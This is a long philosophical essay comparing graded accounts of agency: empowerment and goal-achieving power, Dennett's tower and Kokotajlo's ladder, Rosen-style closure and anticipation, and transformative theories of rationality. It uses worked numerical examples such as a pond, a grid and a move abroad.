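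Klyubin and colleagues tested four versions of this situation on a two-dimensional grid, varying whether the agent could push the box and whether it could see it:

| The agent | Empowerment near the box |
|---|---|
| Can push the box and see it | Higher than elsewhere |
| Can push the box but not see it | The same as elsewhere |
| Can't push the box, whether or not it can see it | Lower than elsewhere, because the box is in the way |

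It may be reasonable to exclude effects that a system can never detect. People who unknowingly carry an infection change what happens to others, but they aren't steering anything. However, adding the wrong sensor can raise empowerment without giving the system any more control over its surroundings. Salge and colleagues describe an agent that can sense every action it has taken. Each sequence of actions then leads to a different sensor state, so the agent's empowerment over three steps is log₂ 125 = 6.97 bits wherever it is on the grid. It would have the same empowerment if it were walled into a single cell, where it could do nothing except remember which way it had tried to go.

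The horizon, meaning how far ahead we look, matters just as much. An agent in the middle of a closed 3 × 3 room can reach five cells in one step, exactly as many as an agent on an open plain. After three steps it can reach nine cells, against 25 on the plain. We can even reverse a ranking by changing the horizon. Compare the agent in the room with one in the middle of a long corridor:

| Steps | Cells within reach in the 3 × 3 room | Cells within reach in the corridor |
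|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 9 | 5 |
| 3 | 9 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 9 |
| 5 | 9 | 11 |

The agent in the room has more empowerment at three steps and less at five, and neither horizon is the correct one. The problem is worse when the agents differ in kind. A natural horizon might be a few seconds for a bacterium and a year for someone planning to move abroad. Using a few seconds for both would leave out nearly everything the human can do, but choosing a separate horizon for each would decide the comparison in advance.

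A very long horizon can also stop the measure from distinguishing between positions. In a connected 10 × 10 maze, an agent with enough steps can reach all 100 cells from anywhere, so every position, whether dead end or crossroads, scores log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because no situation is better than any other for an agent that can do and see everything.

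In continuous space, an agent without noise or limits could produce infinitely many distinguishable outcomes, so researchers have to add noise or limits to the model. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, add noise to the sensors, limit the total power of the agent's actions, and specify which parts of the future state the agent senses. They report that the choice of sensor affects behaviour. In an earlier model, agents that tried to maximize the number of different views they could reach formed a cohesive flock heading one way. When Shah and colleagues simulated 125 agents that each maximized their own empowerment, the group split into two bands heading in opposite directions. The models differ in more than their sensors, so the comparison doesn't isolate the sensors' effect, but it does show that agents that all try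 to keep their futures open can behave very differently.

Tsiokos accounts for the resources that acting uses up, a constraint that seems essential for living things. Feasible empowerment counts only the sequences of actions that the system has enough resources to carry out. If each move on the grid uses one unit of energy, staying put uses none, and the agent starts with two units, it can reach only 13 cells in three steps, and its empowerment falls from 4.64 to 3.70 bits. Tsiokos's calculation compares the total energy used with the starting supply, so it would underestimate the empowerment of an animal that eats along the way.

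Tsiokos also applies two tests that a system without agency should fail. In the simpler test, the system has only one action available, so it has no empowerment at any horizon, however much it moves. In the other, an external schedule determines what happens next and the system's own actions have no effect. The calculation gives one bit if the modeller mistakenly treats the schedule as the system's action, and zero once the mistake is corrected. Babcock and McShea's swimmer in the rip current illustrates the mistake. Whether the current is flowing makes a great difference to where she ends up, but treating the current as her action credits her with a choice she never had.

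These tests are useful safeguards. The second also shows that, before the calculation begins, someone has to decide which variables are the system's actions, and therefore where the system ends and its surroundings start. The channel capacity calculation gives a precise answer wherever that boundary is drawn.

### From reaching states to reaching goals

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that trying to help someone by maximizing her empowerment can go badly. In their example, a person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act, and a robot can set up her surroundings in either of two ways.

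In one arrangement, she has a board with seven switches and can flip one of them, or none, at each step. With eight choices at each of three steps, she has 8³ = 512 possible histories and 9 bits of empowerment, but the robot has blocked all four goals. In the other arrangement, the switches are dead and the goals are open. She can reach any of the four goals at any of the three steps, or reach none, which makes 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 histories and 3.70 bits. A robot that maximized her empowerment would give her the switches.

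The alternative that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues discuss comes from work by Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham. For each goal a person might have, ask how likely she would be to achieve it if she pursued it. In the simplest version, we add up these probabilities and take the logarithm:

power = log₂ (C₁ + C₂ + … + C_N),

where C₁ is the probability of achieving the first goal, and so on. With the goals open, each probability is 1 and she has log₂ 4 = 2 bits. With the switchboard, each is 0 and the power is minus infinity.

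This measure also distinguishes the two agents on the grid, which empowerment could not do. Suppose each possible goal is to end on a particular one of the 25 cells after three steps. The planner would succeed at any of these goals, so its power is log₂ 25 = 4.64 bits. The random agent ignores its goal, so its success probabilities add up to 1, and its power is log₂ 1 = 0. To favour reliable success, Heitzig and Potham apply an exponent greater than 1 to each probability before adding them up, which would leave the planner's power unchanged and push the random agent's below zero.

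The main result of Ruiz-Serra and colleagues is a chain of inequalities that connects the power to achieve goals with empowerment. An observer who watches what happens can learn something about which goal a person was pursuing, and they call this information goal revelation. They prove that, for goals of which she can satisfy only one at a time,

a floor set by her power ≤ goal revelation ≤ information her actual behaviour carries ≤ empowerment.

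The better an agent is at achieving its goals, the higher the minimum empowerment it must have. An agent that can reliably achieve many different goals must therefore have a lot of empowerment, but an agent can have any amount of empowerment without being able to achieve a single goal. Nor does the information that an agent's behavior reveals about its goal guarantee that it can achieve that goal. If a person with two possible goals achieves whichever she pursues 90% of the time, and someone then rewires the controls so that pursuing either goal produces the other, what she does still reveals 0.9 bits about her goal, but her success rate falls to zero.

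To check whether such cases were too contrived to matter, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each, in which every outcome was a possible goal and no one had tampered with the controls. The measures tended to rise and fall together, but the state with the most empowerment also had the most goal revelation only 57.8% of the time.

This is probably the most promising of the three measures for a graded account of agency, since it reflects both how many futures are within reach and whether the system can bring about the one it is aiming for. But it shares a problem with Sripada's latitude, which is that someone has to supply the list of goals. If we include every cell of the grid, a system gets credit for being able to reach places no one would want to go, and if we include only the goals it actually has, an agent with a single obsession scores zero at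 best. A bacterium may never have any goal except to find food and avoid harm, and it isn't clear what it would mean to ask how well it would do if it pursued something else.

### Keeping options open

Empowerment describes the futures within a system's reach, but a system can also act to increase them. Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, propose that intelligent behaviour might arise in this way from a simple physical principle. They consider all the paths a system could follow from its present state X over a period τ, and define the entropy of those paths as

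S_c(X, τ) = −k_B ∫ Pr(path | X) ln Pr(path | X),

where the integral runs over the possible paths and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which converts the result into physical units. The entropy is high when many different paths are about equally likely. They then add a force that pushes the system toward states where this entropy is higher:

F(X₀, τ) = T_c ∇S_c(X, τ), evaluated at the present state X₀.

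T_c sets the strength of the force. A particle near the wall of a box has fewer paths open to it than one in the middle, so the force pushes it toward the centre.

Wissner-Gross and Freer simulated this and three more surprising cases. When they applied the force to a cart with a pole hanging from it, the cart swung the pole upright and kept it balanced, since from there the pole can easily fall in any direction. In another simulation, a large disc could not fit into a tube that held a small disc, so it knocked a second small disc into the tube, which freed the first. In the last, two discs in separate compartments pushed down together on the two ends of a string, which pulled an object within reach. Psychologists use similar puzzles to test chimpanzees and crows for tool use and cooperation.

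The force behind these results differs from empowerment in which futures it counts. Wissner-Gross and Freer count every path the system might follow, including those that result from random disturbances, and their force vanishes if the system and its environment are deterministic. Empowerment counts only differences that the agent's actions can make, and noise tends to reduce it. If a roulette wheel determines what happens next to a gambler tied to a chair, he might have very diverse futures but no influence over which one occurs. Salge and colleagues describe causal entropic forcing as a simpler "proto-empowerment", and add that attempts to derive such a principle from basic physics had so far failed.

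Keeping options open is also different from having a goal. The disc that freed its neighbour from the tube would have freed any object whose release made more paths available, and afterwards it had no reason to do anything with it. An agent that only maximizes empowerment has the same limitation. As Salge and colleagues acknowledge, it will not seek out a goal that someone else cares about unless the goal happens to be a state with high empowerment.

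Most ends require an agent to give up options at some point. An adult who plans to move abroad turns down commitments for a year to stay free to go, but when she gets on the plane she loses many of the futures she had at home. Jung and colleagues compare an agent with high empowerment to a goalkeeper facing a penalty kick, who stands in the middle of the goal because he doesn't know where the ball will go. The comparison works until the ball is kicked. He was standing in the middle only to help him stop the ball, so he then has to dive to one side, where he can reach much less of the goal.

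## Accounts that join self-reference to selection among futures

Some theorists rank agents by how they find out, before acting, which of their possible actions would lead to good outcomes, and by whether they can use the same methods to improve their own thinking. Empowerment includes neither criterion, because it counts the futures a system can reach regardless of how the system chooses among them.

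### Where a creature tests its options

The philosopher Daniel Dennett arranged four kinds of creature in what he called the Tower of Generate and Test. In *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, Godfrey-Smith (2018) traces the tower to Dennett's belief that every kind of adaptive improvement depends on trial and error, in which one process produces variants and another keeps the good ones. The four creatures differ in where the testing happens.

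Suppose some animals live beside a pond where the winter ice is often too thin to walk on. Darwinian creatures are born with a fixed tendency to cross the ice or to go round it. Many of those that cross drown, so caution spreads over the generations, although no individual learns anything. A Skinnerian creature, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, steps onto the ice, falls in and, if it gets out, avoids such ice in future. A Popperian creature, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, imagines stepping onto the ice, foresees the fall and goes round. A Gregorian creature, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, also thinks with tools it got from others, above all language. It may know a rule about how thick the ice has to be, and drill a hole to measure the thickness.

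| Creature | Where a bad option fails | What the failure costs |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | In the lineage | A life |
| Skinnerian | In the individual's own experience | An injury, or a life |
| Popperian | In an inner model | A moment's thought |
| Gregorian | In other individuals' experience, which reaches it through language and other tools | The time it takes to learn the rule |

An inner model can help a creature a lot even if it adds no options. Suppose ten routes lead across the pond, only one is safe, and one fall in five is fatal. A Skinnerian creature that tries new routes at random until it finds the safe one will survive the search about 45% of the time. A Popperian creature with a perfect model will always survive. Both can take the same ten routes, so the model improves selection without increasing the number of futures the creature can reach. It is also a reflexive layer,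 because it has to represent the creature's own actions.

There are intermediate cases. If a creature's model rules out six of the nine dangerous routes and contains no information about the rest, the creature will survive about 74% of the time. In *Comment to Clatterbuck*, Dennett (2018) calls his four creatures deliberate caricatures and describes real animals that fall between the second and the third. A rat that falls ill once after eating something with a new taste will avoid that taste from then on. The rat relies on an association between smell and sickness, which Dennett calls a cheap substitute for a model. It is therefore easy to trick, even though it behaves as if it had a model of what is poisonous. Dennett wants to preserve gradual change while still marking plateaus along the way.

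Dennett built the tower to explain how adaptation and intelligence could arise in a physical world, not to measure agency. But it is easy to read as a graded account, because each creature can reject bad options more efficiently than the one below. It can rank real animals only if they acquire these abilities in a fixed order, and Godfrey-Smith thinks they do only near the bottom of the tower.

Godfrey-Smith adds what he calls Humean creatures, which learn that one event predicts another, as Pavlov's dogs learned that a bell predicted food. This involves no trial and error, because the dog doesn't have to do anything to hear the bell. Animals that learn from the consequences of their actions can apparently all learn in this way too, but the reverse isn't true. For example, the roundworm *C. elegans* can learn that one event predicts another, but surveys of animal learning don't report that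 it learns from reward. Godfrey-Smith treats such gaps cautiously, since it is hard to show that an animal can't learn something. If they are real, the lower part of the tower is sound, though one of its floors doesn't involve generating and testing.

Above the Skinnerian level, he thinks the tower becomes a network. An animal that sees the wind shake a branch and fruit fall to the ground might learn to look for fruit on windy days, or it might realize that it could shake the branch itself. When researchers gave New Caledonian crows and two-year-old children a puzzle like this, the children solved it and the crows did not. Bees can learn to choose the larger of two objects and apply the rule to sizes they have never seen, but they may have no such grasp of cause. An animal could have either ability without the other, so neither ranks above the other.

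An account that places social learning only after inner models also has the order wrong. Red-footed tortoises and stingrays can imitate, and neither is known for being social. Learning from others also doesn't always leave a population better off. In a model by the anthropologist Alan Rogers, imitators do well at first because they don't have to learn by trial and error. As they become common, they increasingly copy one another, and their behaviour goes out of date when the environment changes. The population settles into a mixture of imitators and individual learners, with the same average fitness as if nobody imitated.

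Finally, Godfrey-Smith objects that Dennett sometimes makes it too easy to be Popperian. In some passages, any creature qualifies if it uses information to screen its behaviours before trying them. That would include fish, and Humean learning already does this kind of screening. Godfrey-Smith would require an inner process that assesses an action's consequences, which people certainly have and some mammals and birds may have. Fish and people are therefore on the same floor by Dennett's looser standard but not by Godfrey-Smith's.

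### Learning how to think

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the development of AI, has proposed a longer ladder based on Dennett's. Each of its six levels is a family of algorithms, and the higher ones are more powerful and general but need more computation. The pond can illustrate all of them:

| Level | What the system does | At the pond |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What worked for its ancestors | Avoids ice from birth |
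| 2 | What worked for it in the past | Avoids ice after falling in |
| 3 | What worked for similar things in similar situations | Follows the tracks of an animal its own size |
| 4 | What worked when it imagined various plans | Pictures the ice breaking and goes round |
| 5 | Thinks in ways that have worked for it | Has learned to deliberate longer about ice in March than in January |
| 6 | Thinks in ways that worked for others, or that it predicts will work better | Adopts a neighbour's method for judging ice, or devises a better one |

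This ladder puts imitation below planning, so it fits the tortoises better than Dennett's order does. The two orders don't strictly conflict, because following tracks requires much less than using language.

The first four levels differ in where the system gets its evidence about an action. The last two apply the same sources of evidence to ways of thinking, with level 5 using the source from level 2 and level 6 using those from levels 3 and 4. The ladder joins self-reference directly to selection, since the reflexive layers are there to make the system select better.

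Suppose an animal makes 100 decisions a day, 90 of them routine. Imagining the consequences takes a minute, while following a habit takes a second. If it imagines the consequences every time, it spends 100 minutes a day deciding. If it has learned to do so only in the ten unfamiliar cases, it spends 11.5 minutes and usually does just as well. Kokotajlo's own example is brushing one's teeth, which takes some thought the first few times and very little after that.

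A commenter objected that level 6 combines two very different abilities. People constantly adopt ways of thinking from others, at school for instance, but few can improve a way of thinking by imagining how it would work. Kokotajlo gave an example of both. He had read about a method for making decisions and started using it, which was imitation. Later he read about strange cases in which the method seems to go wrong, imagined how it would behave in them, and modified it. He agreed that imitation and imagined experience should be on separate levels, as they already are lower down, at levels 3 and 4.

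The same commenter placed most humans at levels 4 and 5 and AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, Go and shogi, at level 5. Kokotajlo thought humans reached level 6, though they do most of their thinking at lower levels. If the commenter is right, a program that can only play board games ranks at least as high as most people. The levels describe how a system selects but not how many futures it selects among, so a high level isn't enough for a high degree of agency. Kokotajlo doesn't claim that six is the right number of levels or that this is the best way to divide the algorithms.

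### Planning to plan better

A system at level 4 or above can also use its plans to improve its later plans. The essay *P₂B* centres its account of agents on this ability. Its title is a recursive acronym for "plan to P₂B better". A planner acts to gain data, money or other resources, uses them to make a better plan, and then uses that plan to gain more.

The adult who means to move abroad within a year could go through this loop several times. In January she has savings of €3,000 and is considering three cities she has only read about. In the first turn, she takes weekend work and spends €600 visiting all three. By March her savings have grown to €5,000, and she has learned that one of the cities has no jobs in her field. In the second turn, she spends some of the money on a language course, which she couldn't have afforded in January and wouldn't have known to choose. The course lets her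 read local job advertisements and talk to people who have already moved, one of whom tells her that a work permit takes five months. By May she still hasn't moved, but her plan is much better than it was in January.

*P₂B* argues that a planner need not go round the loop forever without doing what it planned, because better planning is only a convergent instrumental goal, a subgoal that helps with nearly any final goal. When an obvious action leads directly to the final goal, the planner should take it.

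That is the right answer, but often no action is obvious, so the planner has to compare the gain from more preparation with the harm from delay. Suppose the move has a 50% chance of working out if she leaves now, and the first four months of preparation would add 20, 10, 5 and 2 percentage points. If each month of delay is as bad for her as losing 6 points, she should prepare for two months and then go. Another reader of the essay pointed out that a good planner would make this comparison as part of its planning. If so, knowing when to stop is part of planning well and needs no separate rule.

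Kokotajlo defines an agent as a successful loop of this kind, and compares it to a fire, which produces heat that ignites more fuel. He suggests that the loop doesn't always need a planner. A system at level 3 could gather data and resources by copying others that have done so, and in many situations it would look much like a planner. It would do worse where there was nobody suitable to copy. *P₂B* also allows that a planner might mostly follow rules of thumb that give similar results with less computation. So it may be hard to tell from the outside whether a system has a planner.

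The definition could keep the planner, so that agents start at level 4. Kokotajlo prefers to count as an agent any self-sustaining process that gathers generally useful resources and uses them to gather more, and he expects the largest ones to have planners at their centre. On this view, an agent's power depends on how quickly and reliably it does this, and small differences can grow large. If two systems start with equal resources, and one grows by 10% each turn and the other by 12%, the second has about 1.4 times as much after 20 turns and about 2.5 times as much after 50.

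This would give us a scale of power, but a doubtful scale of agency. Mould on a loaf of bread gathers resources and uses them to spread fast. A woman who carries out a difficult plan to earn a fortune and give it all to a hospital ends with less than she had before, yet she is the one steering toward an end. Kokotajlo doesn't think his definition fully captures the ordinary concept of agency, and he describes his theory as an early version without anything like a proof or a decisive experiment.

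### Closure and anticipation

López-Díaz and Gershenson say that an animal differs from a fire because it makes the things that keep it going. A fire spreads while there is fuel and air, but it doesn't build or repair anything that channels the burning. A cell builds the enzymes that speed up its reactions, the ribosomes that build the enzymes, and the membrane that holds everything together.

Following the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, they call this arrangement closure to efficient causation. An efficient cause is whatever brings about a change, such as an enzyme. A system is closed when its own processes make and maintain the efficient causes it depends on. It still takes in food and gives off heat, so it remains open to matter and energy. Genes add another loop, because a cell's DNA helps to build the machinery that reads it. The physicist Howard Pattee called this semantic closure.

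Closure is a kind of self-reference, because the system is both producer and product. López-Díaz and Gershenson argue that a physical system can realize closure only over time. They begin with the mathematics of self-reference developed by the biologist Francisco Varela, in which producer and product must keep exchanging roles. They accept that this doesn't prove that all self-reference takes time, and they rely more on the fact that living parts wear out. Another part has to replace each one before it fails, and that part will need replacing too.

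Suppose a system has two parts, each of which lasts ten hours and builds the other's replacement. If a replacement takes four hours to build, the system can continue as long as it has materials. If it takes twelve, both parts fail before either replacement is ready, and nothing is left to finish the work. A diagram of which part builds which would be the same in both cases, so we need to know the timescales to tell whether the loop can continue.

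López-Díaz and Gershenson therefore give each process a timescale τ. They subtract one timescale from the other in five pairs, and require at least one positive and one negative difference. This is a weaker test for closure than it looks, because the five differences include both τ_ψ − τ_θ and τ_θ − τ_ψ for the processes ψ and θ. If these timescales are five hours and two hours, the differences are 3 and −3, and the requirement is met whatever the other processes do. A simple chain of reactions with no closure could also meet it.

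The timescales are also meant to explain anticipation. Many plants survive frost only if they have made protective proteins beforehand. Suppose this takes two weeks, while frost can arrive overnight. A plant that waited for the first frost would die, so the plant has to start while the weather is still mild, which it can do by responding to the shortening days. Because the process is slow and the threat is fast, what the plant does now has to depend on something that hasn't happened yet.

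To represent such dependencies, López-Díaz and Gershenson describe the system as a network of probabilities, with variables at successive times. One term in it is

p(α at time t + τ | X at time t + τ, C at time t),

where α is the process of sensing, X is the signal from outside and C is something the system built earlier. The same signal can therefore have different effects on two systems with different histories. This matches Rosen's idea of an anticipatory system, whose present behaviour depends on an internal model of what is to come. The model doesn't have to be a separate component, because the whole organization can do the work.

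The step from timescales to anticipation is the weakest part of the argument. The formula only describes the past affecting the present, which happens in a river bed too. Anticipation requires the system to act differently when different futures are likely. López-Díaz and Gershenson acknowledge that agency doesn't follow automatically from their construction, and they propose experiments to look for it separately.

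The plant also shows how much their account differs from Dennett's. Dennett would call it a Darwinian creature and place it at the bottom of his tower, however well it prepares for winter, because its ancestors did the testing. López-Díaz and Gershenson could count it as an agent if it maintains and can revise the structure that guides its preparations.

### Four conditions and a partial order

López-Díaz and Gershenson distinguish four conditions that other writers often run together:

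| Condition | What it requires | What falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | The system regenerates the structures it needs to continue, while exchanging matter and energy with its surroundings | A flame or a whirlpool |
| Goal-directedness | The system's organization favours changes that keep it viable | A thermostat, whose target comes from its user |
| Agency | The system uses an anticipatory structure of its own to adjust its dealings with its surroundings before a future state arrives | A regulator with fixed feedback |
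| Open-endedness | The system can reconstruct the variables, senses, means of action and norms that define its future possibilities | A system that only adjusts numbers within a fixed set of variables |

Their requirement for agency is much stricter than the broad sense of the word, which requires only steering toward an end. Something can be autonomous and goal-directed and still react to disturbances only after they happen.

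Open-endedness requires reconstruction, in which an agent gains a variable that it couldn't observe before. A sailor does this when he gets a barometer, as does a Gregorian creature when it borrows a tool. Two other kinds of change are not reconstruction. If the sailor learns that dark clouds bring storms more often than he thought, he changes only a probability. If he starts judging the weather by the direction of the swell as well as by the clouds, he changes how variables he already observes relate to one another. López-Díaz and Gershenson have a standard mathematical treatment of these two kinds of change, but not yet a complete one of reconstruction.

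López-Díaz and Gershenson delete relations from a diagram of a complete organization, which gives a partial order where some pairs can't be ranked. They reject the ladder that the table might suggest, with agency on the third rung, because living and artificial systems can have some of the conditions without the others.

The complete diagram represents a system that makes its own parts, reads its own instructions, and senses and responds to its surroundings. If we delete the relations for sensing and response, the system still produces and maintains itself but can't adjust to its surroundings. The two diagrams are comparable because the larger one contains everything in the smaller one. López-Díaz and Gershenson describe the larger system as having robust primitive agency and the smaller one as autonomous but not yet an agent.

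After several more deletions, two parts remain, M and L. M is a chain of reactions in which earlier products affect later ones, so it keeps a trace of its past, but it doesn't produce everything that drives it. L is a loop of two processes that maintain each other. Deleting either one leaves the other. M and L are incomparable, meaning that neither ranks below the other, because only M has memory and only L has closure.

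López-Díaz and Gershenson nevertheless call the loop more interesting for agency and treat it as a candidate for minimal autonomy. This preference may be reasonable, but it doesn't follow from the order, which only records which relations a diagram keeps. Someone who thinks memory matters more than self-maintenance could use the same diagrams and prefer the chain.

### What an experiment would look for

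They also propose six signatures that biologists could try to measure:

| Signature | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| Semantic closure index | How much of the machinery that interprets signals the system makes for itself |
| Measurement–control complementarity | How well sensing predicts later action, and action predicts later sensing |
| Anticipatory modulation | How far present action depends on internal variables that reflect possible futures |
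| Affordance reconstruction rate | How often the system gains a new, repeatable way of sensing and acting that keeps it viable |
| Syntactic open-endedness | Whether novelty keeps exceeding what any fixed finite description could generate |
| Viability-corrected skill acquisition | How much skill the system gains for its costs, counted only while it remains viable |

The semantic closure index is the simplest to calculate. Each structure that connects signals to consequences, such as a cell's receptor, is weighted by how much the system's survival depends on it. The index is the share of the total weight that belongs to structures that the system makes itself and that have an effect when an experimenter disturbs them. If three structures have weights 5, 3 and 2, and only the first and third meet both conditions, the index is (5 + 2) ÷ 10 = 0.7. A thermostat scores zero because a factory made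 its sensor.

Researchers need two results to show anticipatory modulation. For the plant, they could first check whether its level of protective protein and the present weather together predict its survival better than the weather alone. They could then block the protein in some plants and do equal but unrelated damage to others. Suppose that survival falls from 90% to 40% in the first group and to 85% in the second. The protein would account for a difference of 45 percentage points that general damage can't explain. Both results are needed because the correlation alone might be accidental and the effect alone might be ordinary feedback.

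Agency requires the first three signatures together, because any one of them can be misleading on its own. For example, an engineered control system could score highly on measurement–control complementarity without making any of its own parts. López-Díaz and Gershenson treat the signatures as a profile and don't combine them into a single score.

They have not yet measured the profile of any system, but they predict how some would score. Chemists have made polymer vesicles, tiny artificial compartments that grow and reproduce without any biological components. These should score low on semantic closure and anticipation, and if they look strongly agentive, the measures are too permissive. The slime mould *Physarum*, a single cell that coordinates its movements without a nervous system, should score higher. If its internal calcium rhythms guide its later actions, disturbing those rhythms should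 impair its behaviour even when the chemical gradients around it stay the same.

### Whether biological agency is testable

These proposals are partly a reply to *Biological agency* (DiFrisco and Gawne, 2025), which describes biological agency as a concept without a research program. DiFrisco and Gawne criticize the view that every organism has a capacity for goal-directed, self-determining activity that neither its physiology and development nor natural selection can explain. They argue that this view is theoretically unsound and that current biology doesn't support it. López-Díaz and Gershenson take the challenge to be that "agency" is an empty label if we can't distinguish it from ordinary mechanism, regulation or stability.

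The science writer Philip Ball, in *A response to 'Biological agency'*, agrees that such bold claims would need strong proof, but complains that DiFrisco and Gawne chose a broad target. López-Díaz and Gershenson do not make the claim DiFrisco and Gawne attack, since they hold that an account of agency still needs molecular and physiological mechanisms. They also ask how an organism produces and maintains those mechanisms.

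They also say it would count against their theory if the systems it classes as strongly agentive only adjusted numbers within a fixed arrangement, if disturbing the supposed anticipatory structure had no specific effect, or if flames and fixed controllers passed the same tests as living things. This is a good answer to the charge that such claims can't be tested, although the measures still need calibration, and researchers have to choose a boundary and a timescale before applying them.

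Experimental evidence is a weaker answer to the charge that the concept of agency adds nothing to the explanation. An experiment can show that a plant makes its own protective protein and that the protein prepares it for frost. DiFrisco and Gawne could accept both results as good physiology and still ask what we learn by calling them agency. The experiment tests whether the plant has a certain organization, but not whether that organization should be called agency.

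One way to defend the name is to show that it is useful. Bourrat and Barron (2026) argue in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization* that explanations in terms of goals can be shorter than step-by-step ones, need less computation, and suggest hypotheses about how something works, though they risk leaving things out. If the idea that a plant is preparing for winter leads somebody to look for a protein that nobody had thought of, the idea has been useful, whatever we call it.

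In Quanta Magazine's *Is life just different* (2026), DiFrisco also objects that agency is a psychological concept that people have traditionally used for human behaviour, and that applying it to all of life risks implying a hidden self-awareness. No measurement could answer this objection, which is partly a dispute about which sense of the word to use. López-Díaz and Gershenson don't claim that a plant is aware of anything, and they could give up the word "agency" without changing any of their predictions.

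### Whether software could qualify

Requiring an agent to make and maintain its own parts seems to rule out every computer program, however well it plans. López-Díaz and Gershenson reply that their theory doesn't depend on what a system is made of. A nonliving synthetic system could qualify if it regenerated its own organization, had norms based on its own viability, and anticipated in the required way.

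They think a trained large language model does not qualify as an agent by itself. It doesn't build or maintain its hardware, its power supply, its training, or any sensors and effectors, and nothing counts as survival or failure for it the way starvation does for a cell. But it could be one component of a larger embodied system that maintained and repaired all these things, and that larger system would be the candidate for agency. Simulating closure wouldn't be enough, because the physical parts have to do the maintaining. They call constructed systems that partly produce their own organization "neomachines" and regard them as a goal for future engineering.

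So the requirement doesn't exclude software as such, but it does exclude any program considered apart from the machinery that runs it. This is fair if the theory concerns only biological agency, as López-Díaz and Gershenson usually describe it, but harder to defend if the theory concerns agency in general. Kokotajlo would count a program as a powerful agent if it gathered data and money and used them to plan better, even if engineers replaced its broken disks. On López-Díaz and Gershenson's account, the same program might be less of an agent than a bacterium.

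It is also unclear how much outside help the requirement allows. Humans can't make vitamin B1, but some of our enzymes don't work without a substance that our cells make from it. So we depend on other organisms for part of what drives our chemistry, not just for raw material. López-Díaz and Gershenson would presumably treat this as a limited dependence, and they suggest recording the evidence for each structure separately rather than answering yes or no. But then a machine that made most of its own repairs and got its chips from a factory might differ from us only in how much it needs from outside.

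People who rely on medical devices show more clearly that the two halves of the account can vary independently. A woman with a pacemaker depends on a device she didn't make and can't repair for the rhythm her heart used to supply, so her body's organization is slightly less closed than it was. But she can foresee as much as before, make the same plans and, if the pacemaker works well, carry out more of them.

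## The view that agents differ in kind

Dennett's tower, Tomasello's tiers and Kokotajlo's ladder all start with a simple creature and add abilities to it. Some philosophers deny that human agency has this structure. In their view, the ability to think about reasons changes what it is to see or want something, so a person doesn't have a rat's mind with extra layers. If they are right, it is misleading to say that a person is more of an agent than a rat, because the two are agents in different ways.

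Boyle (2012) makes the most developed case for this view in *Additive Theories of Rationality*. He calls a theory additive if it first explains perceiving and desiring without mentioning reasons, and then adds rational thought as an independent capacity that monitors and regulates what the creature believes and does. He prefers a transformative theory, on which people's rationality is "their distinctive manner of having powers" rather than one more power they have (quoted in McLear 2022, *Rationality*). Ward, in *Transformative Embodied Cognition*, compares reason on the additive theory to chocolate frosting on a plain cupcake, and reason on the transformative theory to chocolate baked into the cupcake.

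McLear's early examples of transformative theorists include Johann Gottfried von Herder, who wrote in 1772 that humans do not stand above animals "in levels of more or less, but in kind". Herder thought that a creature with reason cannot have merely animal drives or senses, because reason gives all the creature's powers a different direction. His view contradicts a graded account of the difference between animals and people, but it leaves open whether a rat has more agency than a bacterium, or one person more than another.

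### Two problems for an added capacity

Suppose a woman at a party sees an open bottle of wine and wants another glass, but she has to drive home. On an additive theory, her seeing and wanting are the same sort of thing as a dog's seeing and wanting a sausage. On this theory, she also has a separate capacity, which she uses to consider whether to act on the desire. Boyle raises two problems for this theory and compares each to a classic problem for Descartes's view that mind and body are separate substances.

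His Interaction Problem concerns how the separate capacity could deal with perception and desire in the right way. In outline:

1. If an additive theory is true, we can say what perceiving and desiring are without mentioning reasons.
2. When the woman reflects, what she sees has to give her a reason to believe that there is wine on the table.
3. If perception has no connection with reasons in its own nature, it can affect her reflection only by causing changes in it or by being something that it observes.
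4. Merely causing a belief doesn't give her a reason for it. A blow to the head could cause the same belief.
5. If she merely observes her own perception, she learns that an animal is in a certain state, not that there is wine on the table.
6. So an additive theory can't explain how perception bears on her thinking.

Step 3 is the weakest. An additive theorist can reply that a dog's perception already represents the world as being a certain way, and can be accurate or mistaken. A thinker who inherits this kind of perception only has to accept or reject what it represents. Boyle would then have to show that a perception can't support a belief unless the perceiver can reflect on it. This is much less obvious than the claim that a blow to the head can't support a belief.

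The Unity Problem concerns the word "I":

1. On an additive theory, the animal's perceiving and desiring are complete without the capacity that oversees them.
2. Whoever does the overseeing therefore finds the animal's desires already there, as a rider might find that her horse is thirsty.
3. A rider says "it is thirsty" even if she controls the horse perfectly, so control doesn't entitle her to say "I".
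4. But the woman at the party is entitled to say "I want another glass."
5. So an additive theory has to explain what entitles her to say this, and control is not enough.

The obvious answer is that only one animal is involved. The woman, not her capacity, does the overseeing, and she also wants the wine. This establishes whose desire it is, but doesn't explain why she knows it as her own. She knows that her liver is breaking down the first glass only as a doctor would know it. But she doesn't usually discover by observation that she wants a second glass, and she can sometimes settle what she wants by thinking about what would be worth having.

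The additive picture fits some desires. Frankfurt's unwilling addict experiences his craving much as a rider experiences a thirsty horse, and says it isn't really his. But if that is what an alien desire is like, it would be odd for a theory to treat all our desires as alien.

### Which graded accounts the argument reaches

The objection applies most clearly to Tomasello's account. His metacognitive tier monitors and revises decisions, which is close to Boyle's description of an added capacity. Tomasello could reply that a new tier changes how the others work, since an animal that can hold back a response no longer acts on impulse the way a lizard does. But the more he relies on this reply, the less his tiers resemble separate, countable layers.

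The argument also applies to anyone who measures agency by orders of desire. On that view, Frankfurt's wanton corresponds to the animal, and the second-order volition corresponds to what oversees it. The argument applies in part to Sripada, because he thinks that a rabbit and a student select among their options in the same way. A transformative theorist would deny that weighing clover and weighing a career are the same process.

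Other graded accounts don't mention reasons, so the argument doesn't apply to them. Babcock and McShea require only that one structure direct a smaller one inside it. A timer that lowers a thermostat's target at night interacts causally with the thermostat, and nobody expects it to do more. The argument also doesn't affect empowerment, which doesn't depend on how a system chooses its actions.

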